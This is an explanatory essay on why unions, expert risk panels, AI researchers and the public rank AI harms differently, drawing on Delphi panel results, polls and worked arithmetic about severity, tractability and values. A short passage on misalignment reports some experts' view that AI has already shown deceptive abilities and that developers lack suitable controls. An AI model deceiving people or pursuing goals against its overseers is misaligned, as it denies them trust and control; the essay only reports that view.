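# Why affected groups and experts rank AI harms differently

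## What a ranking of AI harms measures, and four reasons why two rankings can differ

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people in many ways. Scheduling software can cut a worker's hours because of faulty data. A fraudster can use a cloned voice to empty a bank account, and a model that is capable enough in biology might help someone build a weapon. Governments, companies and unions can't work on every harm at once, so they put some ahead of others. A risk ranking orders harms by a stated measure, such as the damage people expect from each harm or how much each one worries them.

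In the debate over AI policy, affected groups, regulators and safety researchers tend to rank harms differently. Affected groups are people who bear, or expect to bear, a particular harm from AI and have little say in how the system is built or used. They include warehouse staff under automated monitoring and illustrators whose work went into a training set. Regulators are the public bodies that write or enforce the rules. Safety researchers study how AI could cause serious harm, either through misuse or by escaping human control.

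Safety researchers are only some of the people who research AI, and probably not typical of them. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and reports in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers were very different from the headlines about extinction. The word "expert" is broader still, and covers anyone whom a researcher or a government asks for a judgement because of their work on AI or its risks.

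One comparison is between a workers' list and a risk panel's. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US labour unions, represents nearly 15 million people. It launched its AI agenda in October 2025, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). The AFL-CIO's *Introduction* to AI in the workplace sets out eight principles. Among other things, the federation wants employers to bargain over new technology, give advance notice of job cuts and let a human review automated decisions about pay and firing. It also wants developers to get creative workers' consent and pay them before training on their work.

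The panel's list comes from a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see each other's reasons and may revise their answers. This one asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks. They expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, races between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information.

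The lists overlap a little, since the AFL-CIO also objects to deepfakes that undermine elections. But weapons don't appear among the union principles, and nothing in the panel's top five deals directly with how an employer uses software on its staff. The federation wrote down what it wants employers and legislators to do, while the panel estimated damage, so two people who agreed on every fact and value could still write these two lists. The difference therefore doesn't show that workers underrate catastrophe or that experts have lost touch with working life.

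### Four questions behind one word

Two rankings can differ partly because "risk" has several common meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes. In ordinary speech, the word can refer to a harm, such as lung cancer, or to its cause, such as smoking. Analysts also use it for a probability, or for an expectation value, which is the probability of a bad event multiplied by some measure of its severity, such as the number of deaths. This last meaning entered risk analysis with a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and is now the standard technical one in many disciplines.

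The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines risk under the Act as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't specify how to combine them. *Risk levels*, from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the higher an application's risk, the stricter the regulation.

People who compile rankings of AI harms ask at least four questions, and all four go by the name of ranking risks:

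- How likely is the harm?
- How severe would it be if it happened?
- How worried are you about it?
- What should we deal with first?

The answers measure likelihood, severity, concern and priority. Likelihood and severity combine into expected severity, which is the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. Events can in principle prove an estimate of expected severity wrong. Concern is a fact about the person who feels it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it depends heavily on things that traditional measures of risk omit, such as whether people feel in control. Priority is a recommendation, so it also depends on what a remedy costs and who could carry it out.

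The same people give very different answers to these questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from early summer 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. The title is a little unfair, because a voter may expect extinction and still think that no politician can do much about it, or may need help with the rent sooner.

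Concern about a harm can also be far more common than the belief that it will happen. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People can reasonably worry about an outcome they think unlikely if it is bad enough. For jobs, belief is more common than concern. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades, but when Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked employed adults in March about their own job, only 30% were concerned that AI might make it obsolete. Pew asked for a forecast and Quinnipiac for a feeling, but their questions also differed in whose jobs were at stake and over what period.

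*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) offers a more direct test, because its respondents answered both kinds of question about the same scenarios. In the study, 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts each rated 15 of 71 scenarios. They judged how likely each scenario was within ten years and how risky it would be for them personally. Each respondent's average likelihood rating correlated only weakly with their average risk rating, at 0.21 among the public and 0.14 among the experts, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The lower figure could be due to chance, because there were so few experts. A strong correlation was unlikely in any case, because some scenarios were welcome, such as AI creating many jobs. Still, it would be a mistake to infer one rating from the other.

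Expert panels have the same problem. Overreliance on AI came eighth of the 24 risks when Saeri and colleagues asked their panel for its top concerns, and twentieth by severity. (Experts rated severity only in their own fields, while everyone voted on concerns, so the difference is partly one of who answered.)

Many priority questions also do not force a choice. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten adults wanted the US government to prioritise protecting workers, and eight in ten wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Respondents could give both the highest mark, so the result does not show which they would put first. Answers also depend on which other issues are listed and what time frame the question sets. GZERO Media (2026) describes a survey of 15 countries that asked people to look five years ahead. Slightly more than one in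 three counted the development of AI among their main worries, compared with the 6% of US voters who named AI as a top-two issue.

### Who counts as affected

For the Delphi panel, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines affected stakeholders as entities "indirectly affected by AI decisions or outputs" and puts AI users in a separate class. If an algorithm rejects a job applicant, the applicant is an affected stakeholder and the recruiter who runs the algorithm is a user. This distinction works well enough for a hiring tool, but not for what the panel called a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars lost, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. An engineered pandemic would threaten the applicant, the recruiter, the regulator and the safety researcher alike, so "affected" would no longer distinguish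 one group from another.

Tying the term to a particular harm, and to a lack of say over the system, restores the contrast, but it also tilts research on affected groups towards near-term harms before anyone has answered a question. People can organise or answer a questionnaire only about harms they can identify, and most of those have already begun. The research will also miss some present harms. For example, the AFL-CIO points out that employers can use AI to monitor and evaluate workers who do not know about it.

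Surveys cannot include people who are not yet born, even though they might suffer most of the harm from a lasting catastrophe. Anyone who speaks for them, including safety researchers, can only argue about what they would want.

Studies also define "expert" differently. Saeri and colleagues required at least two years in a relevant role or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* required only basic knowledge of AI and more than a year in the field. Two surveys that report a gap between "experts" and "the public" may therefore be comparing different groups.

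### Four explanations for a real disagreement

When two parties answer the same question about the same harms and still rank them differently, the difference could come from salience, information, tractability or values. Each of these four explanations predicts something different, so evidence can in principle distinguish them.

Salience is how readily a harm comes to mind, whatever its size. A worker who deals with a scheduling algorithm every morning thinks of it before a hypothetical weapon, while a researcher who tests models for dangerous knowledge all day thinks of the weapon first. If salience explains why two rankings differ, the rankings should change when news coverage changes, or when an interviewer reads out a list of harms that respondents had forgotten, even if their estimates of each harm's probability and size stay the same. Political scientists use the word differently. In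 *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), for instance, salience is an issue's rank among the problems that the public thinks important, so it is itself a ranking and cannot explain one.

The information explanation is that the two groups hold different beliefs about how likely a harm is or how much damage it would do. Evidence for it would be that, once both groups have seen the same facts, their estimates move closer together and their rankings do too. Comparing informed with uninformed people gives weaker evidence. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* reviews research finding that computer science students trust AI more than the general public does, but people who trust technology may be more likely to study it. Experts also don't always have the better information. For example, staff who work under a monitoring system know things about it that its designers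 do not.

Tractability is how much of a harm a given effort or budget would remove. A union can bargain over scheduling software next month but can do almost nothing about a biological weapon, so it may sensibly put the software first even if it considers the weapon far worse. This explanation fits when two parties agree on severity and disagree only about priority, or when a party reorders its list after gaining new powers. Severity rankings deliberately leave tractability out. Saeri and colleagues, for example, did not ask their panel how tractable each risk was, though they acknowledge that decision-makers would want to know.

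The last reason is that people hold different values. A value weight is how much a person counts one kind of harm, or harm to one kind of victim, against another. The victim may be a poor person, someone not yet born, or the person doing the ranking. Anyone who builds a single scale of severity has to choose such weights. Saeri and colleagues ask how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression on their own scale, which no measurement can answer. Values also affect how much proof a person demands before acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a suspected defect in an aircraft engine, where delaying a flight needlessly is a much smaller error than flying with a faulty engine. With AI, people disagree about which error is worse.

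If different values explain a gap between two rankings, the gap should remain when both groups accept the same figures. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* summarises some precedent from outside AI, a 2007 comparison of 375 laypeople and 46 experts on nanotechnology. The two groups differed in their value judgements as well as their knowledge.

### How one order can have several causes

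Suppose there are three harms, with invented figures. Harm A has a 1% chance of severely injuring 1,000,000 people, which makes 10,000 expected injuries, 1,000 of them among the poorest tenth of the population. Harm B is certain to injure 6,000 people, all in the poorest tenth. Harm C has a 50% chance of injuring 16,000 people, which makes 8,000 expected injuries, 4,000 of them among the poorest tenth. A party that ranks by expected injuries puts A first, then C, then B.

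Another party ranks them B, C, A. The table gives three ways to get there.

| What the party counts | Harm A | Harm B | Harm C | Order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Expected injuries | 10,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | A, C, B |
| The same, with the poorest tenth counted three times | 12,000 | 18,000 | 16,000 | B, C, A |
| Expected injuries that one budget would remove | 500 | 3,000 | 1,600 | B, C, A |
| Expected injuries, with lower odds for A and C | 1,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | B, C, A |

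The first reason is a difference in values. Harm A scores 9,000 for everyone else plus three times 1,000 for the poorest tenth, and the other scores are calculated the same way. Any weight above 2 is enough to reverse the order to B, C, A, because with a weight of w the scores are 9,000 + 1,000w for A, 6,000w for B and 4,000 + 4,000w for C.

In the tractability row, the party counts every injury equally but has one budget, which would prevent 50% of B, 20% of C or 5% of A. In the last row, it holds different beliefs about how likely the harms are, giving A a 0.1% chance and C a 25% chance. It has to differ on both, because if it differed only on C, A would still rank first.

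Attention alone could produce the same order without any arithmetic. Someone who sees the victims of B every week, reads about C now and then and has never heard of A will also rank the harms B, C, A.

Causes can also combine to make two rankings differ, in which case there may be no single right explanation. Suppose a party gives the poorest tenth a weight of 1.5, and puts the chance of A at 0.5% and of C at 40%. The weight alone would leave the order at A, C, B, and the beliefs alone would make it C, B, A. Together they give 9,000 for B, 8,000 for C and 5,250 for A, which is the full reversal.

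So a ranking does not reveal its cause, and the same is true of real survey results. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 212 members of the public with 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI. Among the public, 90% opposed letting companies train models on copyrighted work without explicit consent, compared with 64% of the practitioners. Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find licensing slow and expensive, that their pay and careers may benefit from easy access to data, and that the public may doubt that better products justify the harm to uncompensated creators. The gap could therefore reflect different views of how practical the remedy is, the weight people give their own interests, or different beliefs about the benefits. The survey cannot show which explanation is right because it recorded only how far people agreed with a statement.

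## How expert panels and researchers rank AI harms

Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel to estimate how likely each of 24 risks was to cause small, large or catastrophic harm by 2030, and many of the experts also wrote down their reasons. These answers make it possible to see how much of the final ranking comes from the experts and how much from the scale they had to use.

The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers found 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks and sorted most of them into 24 categories. They range from familiar risks, such as fraud and loss of privacy, to more speculative ones, such as misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with those of its designers or users.

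The panel's 272 members came from 37 countries, though 79% were from Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities and 4% at frontier AI companies. Saeri and colleagues collected the experts' first answers in September 2025 and their revisions in October and November. Of the 272 members, 214 completed all three rounds.

### How the severity scale works

The experts spread 100 points across five severity levels for each risk in their own field, giving more points to the levels they thought more likely. The scale covers ten areas of harm, three of which appear here.

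| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
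| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide |

MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told the experts to rate each risk at the highest level that any of its types of harm reached. A risk could therefore count as catastrophic because of a $100 billion loss in which nobody died.

The main ranking uses the average severity level, on a scale from 1 to 5. Because each step up the scale is so large, this average gives rare disasters much less weight than a calculation of expected deaths or dollar losses would. Suppose one risk is certain to cause a loss of $100 million, while another has a 50% chance of doing negligible damage and a 50% chance of costing $100 billion. Both score 3.0, but the second risk's expected loss is about 500 times as large.

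The severity levels also don't match very well across areas of harm. Level 3 starts at one death or a loss of $1 million, while level 5 starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across areas, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths. The financial scale also has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. They created it when they raised the threshold for catastrophe, because some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year.

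### The five most severe risks

These are the panel's five highest scores under what Saeri and colleagues call business as usual, where organisations and governments carry on as they are. The last column gives the chance of catastrophe if they instead make some effort to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
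|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |

The 7% for false information comes from the trade news site PPC Land.

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order within the top five means very little. Which harms make the top five also depends on the measure. The panel gave misalignment about a 17% chance of catastrophe, and PPC Land reports the same figure for environmental harm, such as the energy use and carbon footprint of data centres. Both figures are well above the one for false information, which made the top five because experts expected it to cause a good deal of moderately severe harm.

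The categories also overlap, so a government that added up their scores would count some disasters twice. "Dangerous capabilities" covers what AI systems can do, whether harm then comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to cause harm, so an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in either category. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems, and much of its harm would arrive through the other categories. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study, told Kristin Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that it is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

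### What a 10% chance of catastrophe means

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These probabilities cover financial losses and damage to democracy as well as the loss of a million lives, and the same event could count under several risks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely at least one catastrophe was.

They also describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe, rather than calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the scale could push a risk across the 10% line. Yet they argue, citing guidelines for US dams, that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That conclusion holds only if the figures are roughly accurate as probabilities. The figures are much stronger evidence that many specialists are seriously worried.

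It is also somewhat unclear what the experts were estimating. The survey asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk. Vasco Grilo, a reader of the forum post announcing the study, *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), asked how much the answers would change if they covered all sources of risk and not only AI. Grilo suggested that if the answers would barely change, AI might not have increased the risks at all, and might only have become associated with them as it spread.

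One panellist had raised a similar problem during the study, citing a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. An expert could count all the resulting deaths, or only the additional deaths compared with the likely alternative, perhaps an expensive blood test that the same patients could not get. Two experts who agreed about the formula could therefore give very different answers.

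### What mitigation would change

The panel also scored every risk assuming that organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it. Average severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, but each still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. Five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, and power centralisation was at 11%, as was inequality and unemployment.

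With some mitigation in place, the panel thought a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment was more likely (11%) than one from an AI race (7%). This ranking is much closer to the worries of a union federation such as the AFL-CIO than the panel's top five suggests.

The falls may indirectly indicate how tractable each risk is. Risks that began with a high chance of catastrophe generally fell furthest, and Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or they may have had further to fall. The last reason can't explain all the differences, because competitive dynamics and environmental harm both started at about 17%, but the first fell by 10 percentage points and the second by only 5. This comparison is suggestive at best, since different experts rated the two risks and only 34 rated environmental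 harm.

One expert expected large models and data centres to keep consuming energy. Another described inequality as "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems", and a third thought power centralisation would be hard to reduce because the companies that build AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. Saeri and colleagues conclude that such problems call for competition policy and labour protections more than for work by developers' safety teams.

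This scenario's weakness is that it does not specify the mitigations. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring experts on a particular budget, and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. An expert who pictured generous support for displaced workers would give unemployment a lower score than one who pictured safety tests for new models.

### Where work, discrimination and privacy come

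The study includes the harms that affected groups raise most often, but none of them is in the top five. These harms include inequality and unemployment, a category that covers job loss, worse jobs and workers' dependence on exploitative employers, and the devaluation of human effort, which includes damage to creative industries. The panel estimated that, with mitigations, the devaluation of human effort, discrimination and loss of privacy each had between a 5% and 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

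The lower rankings of these harms are weak evidence that experts consider them small. None of the scale's ten areas of harm covers jobs or working conditions, so experts had to rate job losses as another kind of harm, usually a financial one. One panellist quoted by PPC Land argued that if 200 graphic designers who earned $50,000 a year each lost a year's work to AI, the damage would already exceed $1 million, even if the rest of society gained. The loss would be $10 million, which counts as substantial on the scale, the same level as up to 99 casualties. At that salary, 2 million people would have to lose a year's pay before the loss counted as catastrophic. That would be a terrible recession, but most readers don't imagine a recession when they hear that experts fear an AI catastrophe.

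The scale had no obvious place for other effects of losing work, such as the loss of a craft or of control over one's day. Saeri and colleagues admit that experts may have found the scale's thresholds easier to imagine for security disasters than for gradual social and economic change.

Discrimination had its own column, but only systemic oppression on a global scale counted as catastrophic. One panellist expected biased systems in hiring, credit, insurance, healthcare and criminal justice to harm millions of people, and gave 70 points to substantial harm, 30 to severe harm and none to catastrophe. That works out at 3.3, not far below the 3.44 that put false information in the top five. This expert's concern does not show up in the catastrophe figures.

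The results for industries also need careful reading. The panel rated arts, entertainment and recreation fairly low for vulnerability, which may surprise an illustrator or a musician. That category includes theatres, museums and casinos, but publishing, film and recorded sound belong to the information sector. The panel rated that sector among the most vulnerable, along with finance and national security.

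### How the experts disagree with themselves and each other

In the vote on top concerns, each expert could pick up to three of the 24 risks. Only 26.8% of the panel picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Next came power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%), and loss of consensus reality (21.6%).

Part of this spread comes from how the list divides the subject. Disinformation (deliberate campaigns) and loss of consensus reality (people drifting into separate versions of the truth) are closely related but listed separately. A single category covering both would have had a share between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many experts chose both, and could easily have come first.

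The differences between experts' concerns and their severity ratings are harder to explain. Competitive dynamics and false information ranked in the top five for severity but not for concern. Saeri and colleagues report the largest gap for overreliance, which ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity. They suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind more easily than their size warrants, or that experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

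The scale may have missed some harms, because the definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI, inappropriate relationships with it and weaker social ties, and none of the ten areas of harm fits these well. Experts may also give extra weight to harms that have already begun. One expert explained that their top concerns were "already materialising", and gave the example of biased systems that influence court decisions, organ allocation and medical triage.

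Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so it should be possible to compare the 111 panellists who claimed expertise in overreliance with the 161 who didn't. If the first group chose overreliance as a top concern at least as often as the second, its high ranking can't be due mainly to panellists without that expertise.

Experts also disagreed with each other, most sharply about the probability of the worst outcomes. On misalignment, some panellists argued that AI can't have goals of its own, so any harm would come from human values in the model. Others thought that AI had already shown deceptive abilities and that developers had not widely adopted suitable controls. The average estimate of about 17% may therefore reflect hardly anyone's view, since a panel split evenly between people who say 0% and people who say 34% would produce the same figure. The panellists still disagreed after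 three rounds of reading each other's reasons, and there is no historical record of such events to settle the question.

### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The panel agreed much more about who would suffer. It rated AI users and affected stakeholders, such as members of the public and employees subject to automated decisions, as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. It rated companies that supply computing power, cloud services or data as the least vulnerable. Developers fell in between because they face lawsuits and reputational damage but not the direct harm.

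Responsibility followed almost the opposite pattern. For most risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and minimal to moderate responsibility to affected stakeholders. One panellist argued that affected stakeholders "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

Some experts objected to holding developers responsible. One compared AI to a knife when discussing discrimination, and argued that if the law blames manufacturers for stabbings, they will make blunt knives that are useless to everyone else, and attackers will find another weapon. Another said that people often prod a model into producing toxic content and are not innocent victims. Supporters of developer responsibility replied that developers choose the design and default settings, and that preventing a problem at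 its source works better than dealing with it afterwards.

More data would not resolve this argument. Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreement about vulnerability, which is mostly about facts, from disagreement about responsibility, which is mostly about values. But their question makes the values harder to see because it defined responsibility as a mixture of who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm. A government might score highly because it has a duty to protect people, and a developer because it contributed to the harm.

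In other industries, too, the people who suffer harm are often not the ones who must prevent it. Airline passengers don't inspect engines, and people who live near a nuclear plant don't run it. Saeri and colleagues argue that mandatory standards, enforcement and liability make those responsible protect the people at risk, and that AI mostly lacks these safeguards. A developer that slows down to make its product safer bears the burden alone, while everyone benefits. If this is right, affected groups have good reason to prioritize having a say over AI systems, however severe they think each harm is.

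### Why a survey of AI researchers looks so different

In the University College London survey of 4,260 authors of AI papers, conducted in June and July 2024, only 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction, as their single main worry. This result seems much less alarming than that of a panel that saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 risks, but the two groups were recruited differently and answered different questions, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

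The Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risk and governance, some of whom volunteered. Of the 826 people Saeri and colleagues can confirm received an invitation, one in five completed the survey. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The panellists rated only the fields they knew best, where their concern may be greatest. The London team started with people who had written AI papers, many of whom do research that has little to do with danger. Specialists in a hazard may worry about it more because they understand it better, or they may have chosen the field because they were already worried, and neither survey can distinguish between these explanations.

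Differences in the questions widen the gap further. The London respondents could name only one main worry, so a researcher who thought extinction quite possible, but disinformation more urgent, would not be among the 3%. The Delphi panellists had three choices, and PPC Land reports that 18% used one of them for misalignment, the closest option to existential risk. If those experts had been allowed only one choice, and were equally likely to keep any of their three, the share would have dropped to 6%. The comparison is rough because misalignment and existential risk are not the same thing, but the number of choices alone could account for much of the difference.

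Every expert who filled in the Delphi form also had to decide how many points to give a catastrophic level of each risk, whereas people who write down their own main worry aren't prompted to consider catastrophe. The panel's threshold for catastrophe was also far below extinction. An expert could, without contradiction, give a 20% chance to a $100 billion cyberattack and regard the end of humanity as science fiction.

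Even when surveys ask directly about mass death, their results depend on how they define it. Saeri and colleagues cite two forecasting exercises that estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2030, with estimates ranging from 0.01% to 0.35%. One of them, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths. Its forecasters also put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That probability is unrelated to the London survey's 3%, which is a share of people.

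Critics of estimates of extinction risk object that there are no past cases to check them against, and that answers can shift with the framing of the question. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. These objections apply to any precise figure for extinction, including a low one. They apply less to the Delphi panel's estimates for harms such as cybercrime, because experts can base those partly on past damage.

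## How the general public's concerns compare with experts'

Experts' answers depend so much on the question that comparing them with the general public's means little unless both groups were asked the same thing. For the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked both groups about the same seven worries. They surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and, between August and October, 1,013 people in the United States who had written for or presented at an AI conference. The 21 conferences covered business, ethics and social science as well as technical research, so these experts are more like the London survey's researchers than the Delphi panel's risk specialists.

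The table shows the share of each group who were extremely or very concerned. Each figure is the sum of two rounded percentages, so it could be off by one percentage point.

| Harm | Public | Experts | Public rank | Expert rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI impersonating people | 78% | 65% | 1 | 2 |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% | 59% | 2 | 3 |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% | 3 | 1 |
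| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% | 4 | 5 |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% | 5 | 6 |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% | 6 | 7 |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% | 7 | 4 |

The widest gap between the public and experts, 31 points, is on job loss. Yet job loss ranked sixth of the seven concerns for the public and last for the experts. When counting only people who were extremely concerned, it came last in both groups.

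### Level and order

Two groups can differ in how much they worry overall or in how they rank the harms. Averaged over the seven harms, 63% of the public and 52% of the experts were highly concerned, so the public's higher overall concern accounts for about 11 points of the 31-point gap on job loss. The other 20 points are specific to job loss, where concern was 27 points below the experts' average but only 7 points below the public's.

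Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders match and ignores level. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items, d is the difference between an item's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose one group ranks five harms 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks the same harms 3, 1, 2, 5, 4. The differences are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 8. The correlation is therefore 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. That sounds like decent agreement, but if you shuffled five items at random, you would get 0.6 or more about one time in six.

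For the seven Pew items, the squared differences in rank add up to 18 and the correlation is 0.68. Half of the 18 comes from bias, about which the two groups were equally concerned, and only 1 comes from job loss, about which they differed most, so the correlation can't replace the percentages. The public's four lowest-ranked harms are also within three points of each other, and sampling error could easily change their order. Depending on their true order, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.89.

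The formula also works only if both lists contain the same items. The Delphi panel's 24 risks don't match the worries listed in a typical poll, so any correlation between them would mostly reflect how someone paired the items.

The gap in levels of concern is much wider when people are asked about AI in general. McClain and colleagues found that 51% of the public but only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally more than it harmed them, compared with 24% of the public. But the groups nearly agreed about regulation, with 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worrying more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much.

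Many experts also expect AI to reduce some kinds of jobs. They were less likely than the public to expect AI to reduce the total number of jobs over 20 years (39% against 64%), but 73% of each group expected fewer cashiers. Experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer truck drivers (62% against 33%). Some experts may think new jobs will replace the old ones, since 19% expected AI to increase the total, compared with 5% of the public.

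### How much weight each group gives to risk

A German study helps explain the gap in overall attitudes. In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) reported earlier on the survey cited above as *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. Besides likelihood and risk, respondents rated how useful each scenario was and whether it would be good or bad overall. Brauner and colleagues conclude that the public gives risk about half as much weight as benefit when judging a scenario overall, while experts give it about a third as much.

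They did not ask anyone for these weights. They used a regression, which finds the formula that best predicts one rating from others. Here the formula is

value = a + b × benefit + c × risk

and the method picks the a, b and c that make the squared errors in the predicted values as small as possible. The weight on benefit is b, and the weight on risk is c, which should be negative.

A simple correlation between risk and value would not be enough, because people who see more risk in AI also tend to see less benefit. Part of that correlation therefore belongs to benefit. The regression removes it by asking, in effect, how value differs between people who see the same benefit but different amounts of risk. When every rating is in standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), the weight on risk follows from three correlations:

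c = (r(risk, value) − r(benefit, value) × r(risk, benefit)) / (1 − r(risk, benefit)²)

Among the public, these correlations were −0.749, 0.869 and −0.639, which gives risk a weight (c) of about −0.33. Swapping risk and benefit in the formula gives benefit a weight (b) of 0.66, about twice as large. Among the experts, the correlations were −0.418, 0.712 and −0.295, which gives weights of −0.23 for risk and 0.64 for benefit. The two groups therefore weigh benefit almost equally, but the public gives more weight to risk.

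The expert weight is uncertain, however, because only 119 experts took part. Brauner and colleagues call the difference between the groups significant, but a rough calculation from the same correlations puts the experts' risk weight between 0.10 and 0.36 (ignoring the minus sign), a range that includes the public's 0.33.

The weights also may not reflect how people reason. Someone who dislikes AI may rate a scenario as risky, useless and bad without weighing risks against benefits. Brauner and colleagues similarly suggest that people may adjust their views of risk and benefit to avoid feeling ambivalent. A weight on risk in general also doesn't show which risks people rank first.

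The scenario ratings are more informative about order. On a scale from −100 to 100, the public's average risk rating was 35 and the experts' was 19. But the two groups largely agreed on which scenarios would be good and which would be bad. Across the 71 scenarios, the correlation between their average value ratings was 0.86, calculated from the ratings themselves instead of their ranks. The correlation between their likelihood ratings was somewhat lower, at 0.73.

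However, experts saw more personal risk than the public did in AI that favours certain groups of people (62 against 38), in criminal misuse (78 against 68) and in AI that writes news independently (70 against 50). The public thought it much more likely than experts did that AI would destroy humanity, escape human control or make people lonely. Everyone rated just 15 scenarios, so each expert average comes from only about 25 people and the smaller differences may not mean much.

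### British polling and the London survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), the London team of O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues compared the concerns of AI researchers with those of the British public. It used a list of possible harms from a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, the UK's official statistics agency. Both groups picked the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction.

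O'Donovan and colleagues expected the two groups to hold very different views and were surprised by how closely they agreed on harms. The groups were much further apart on AI's benefits and on whether the risks outweigh them. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. The risks outweighed the benefits for 28% of the public and 9% of researchers.

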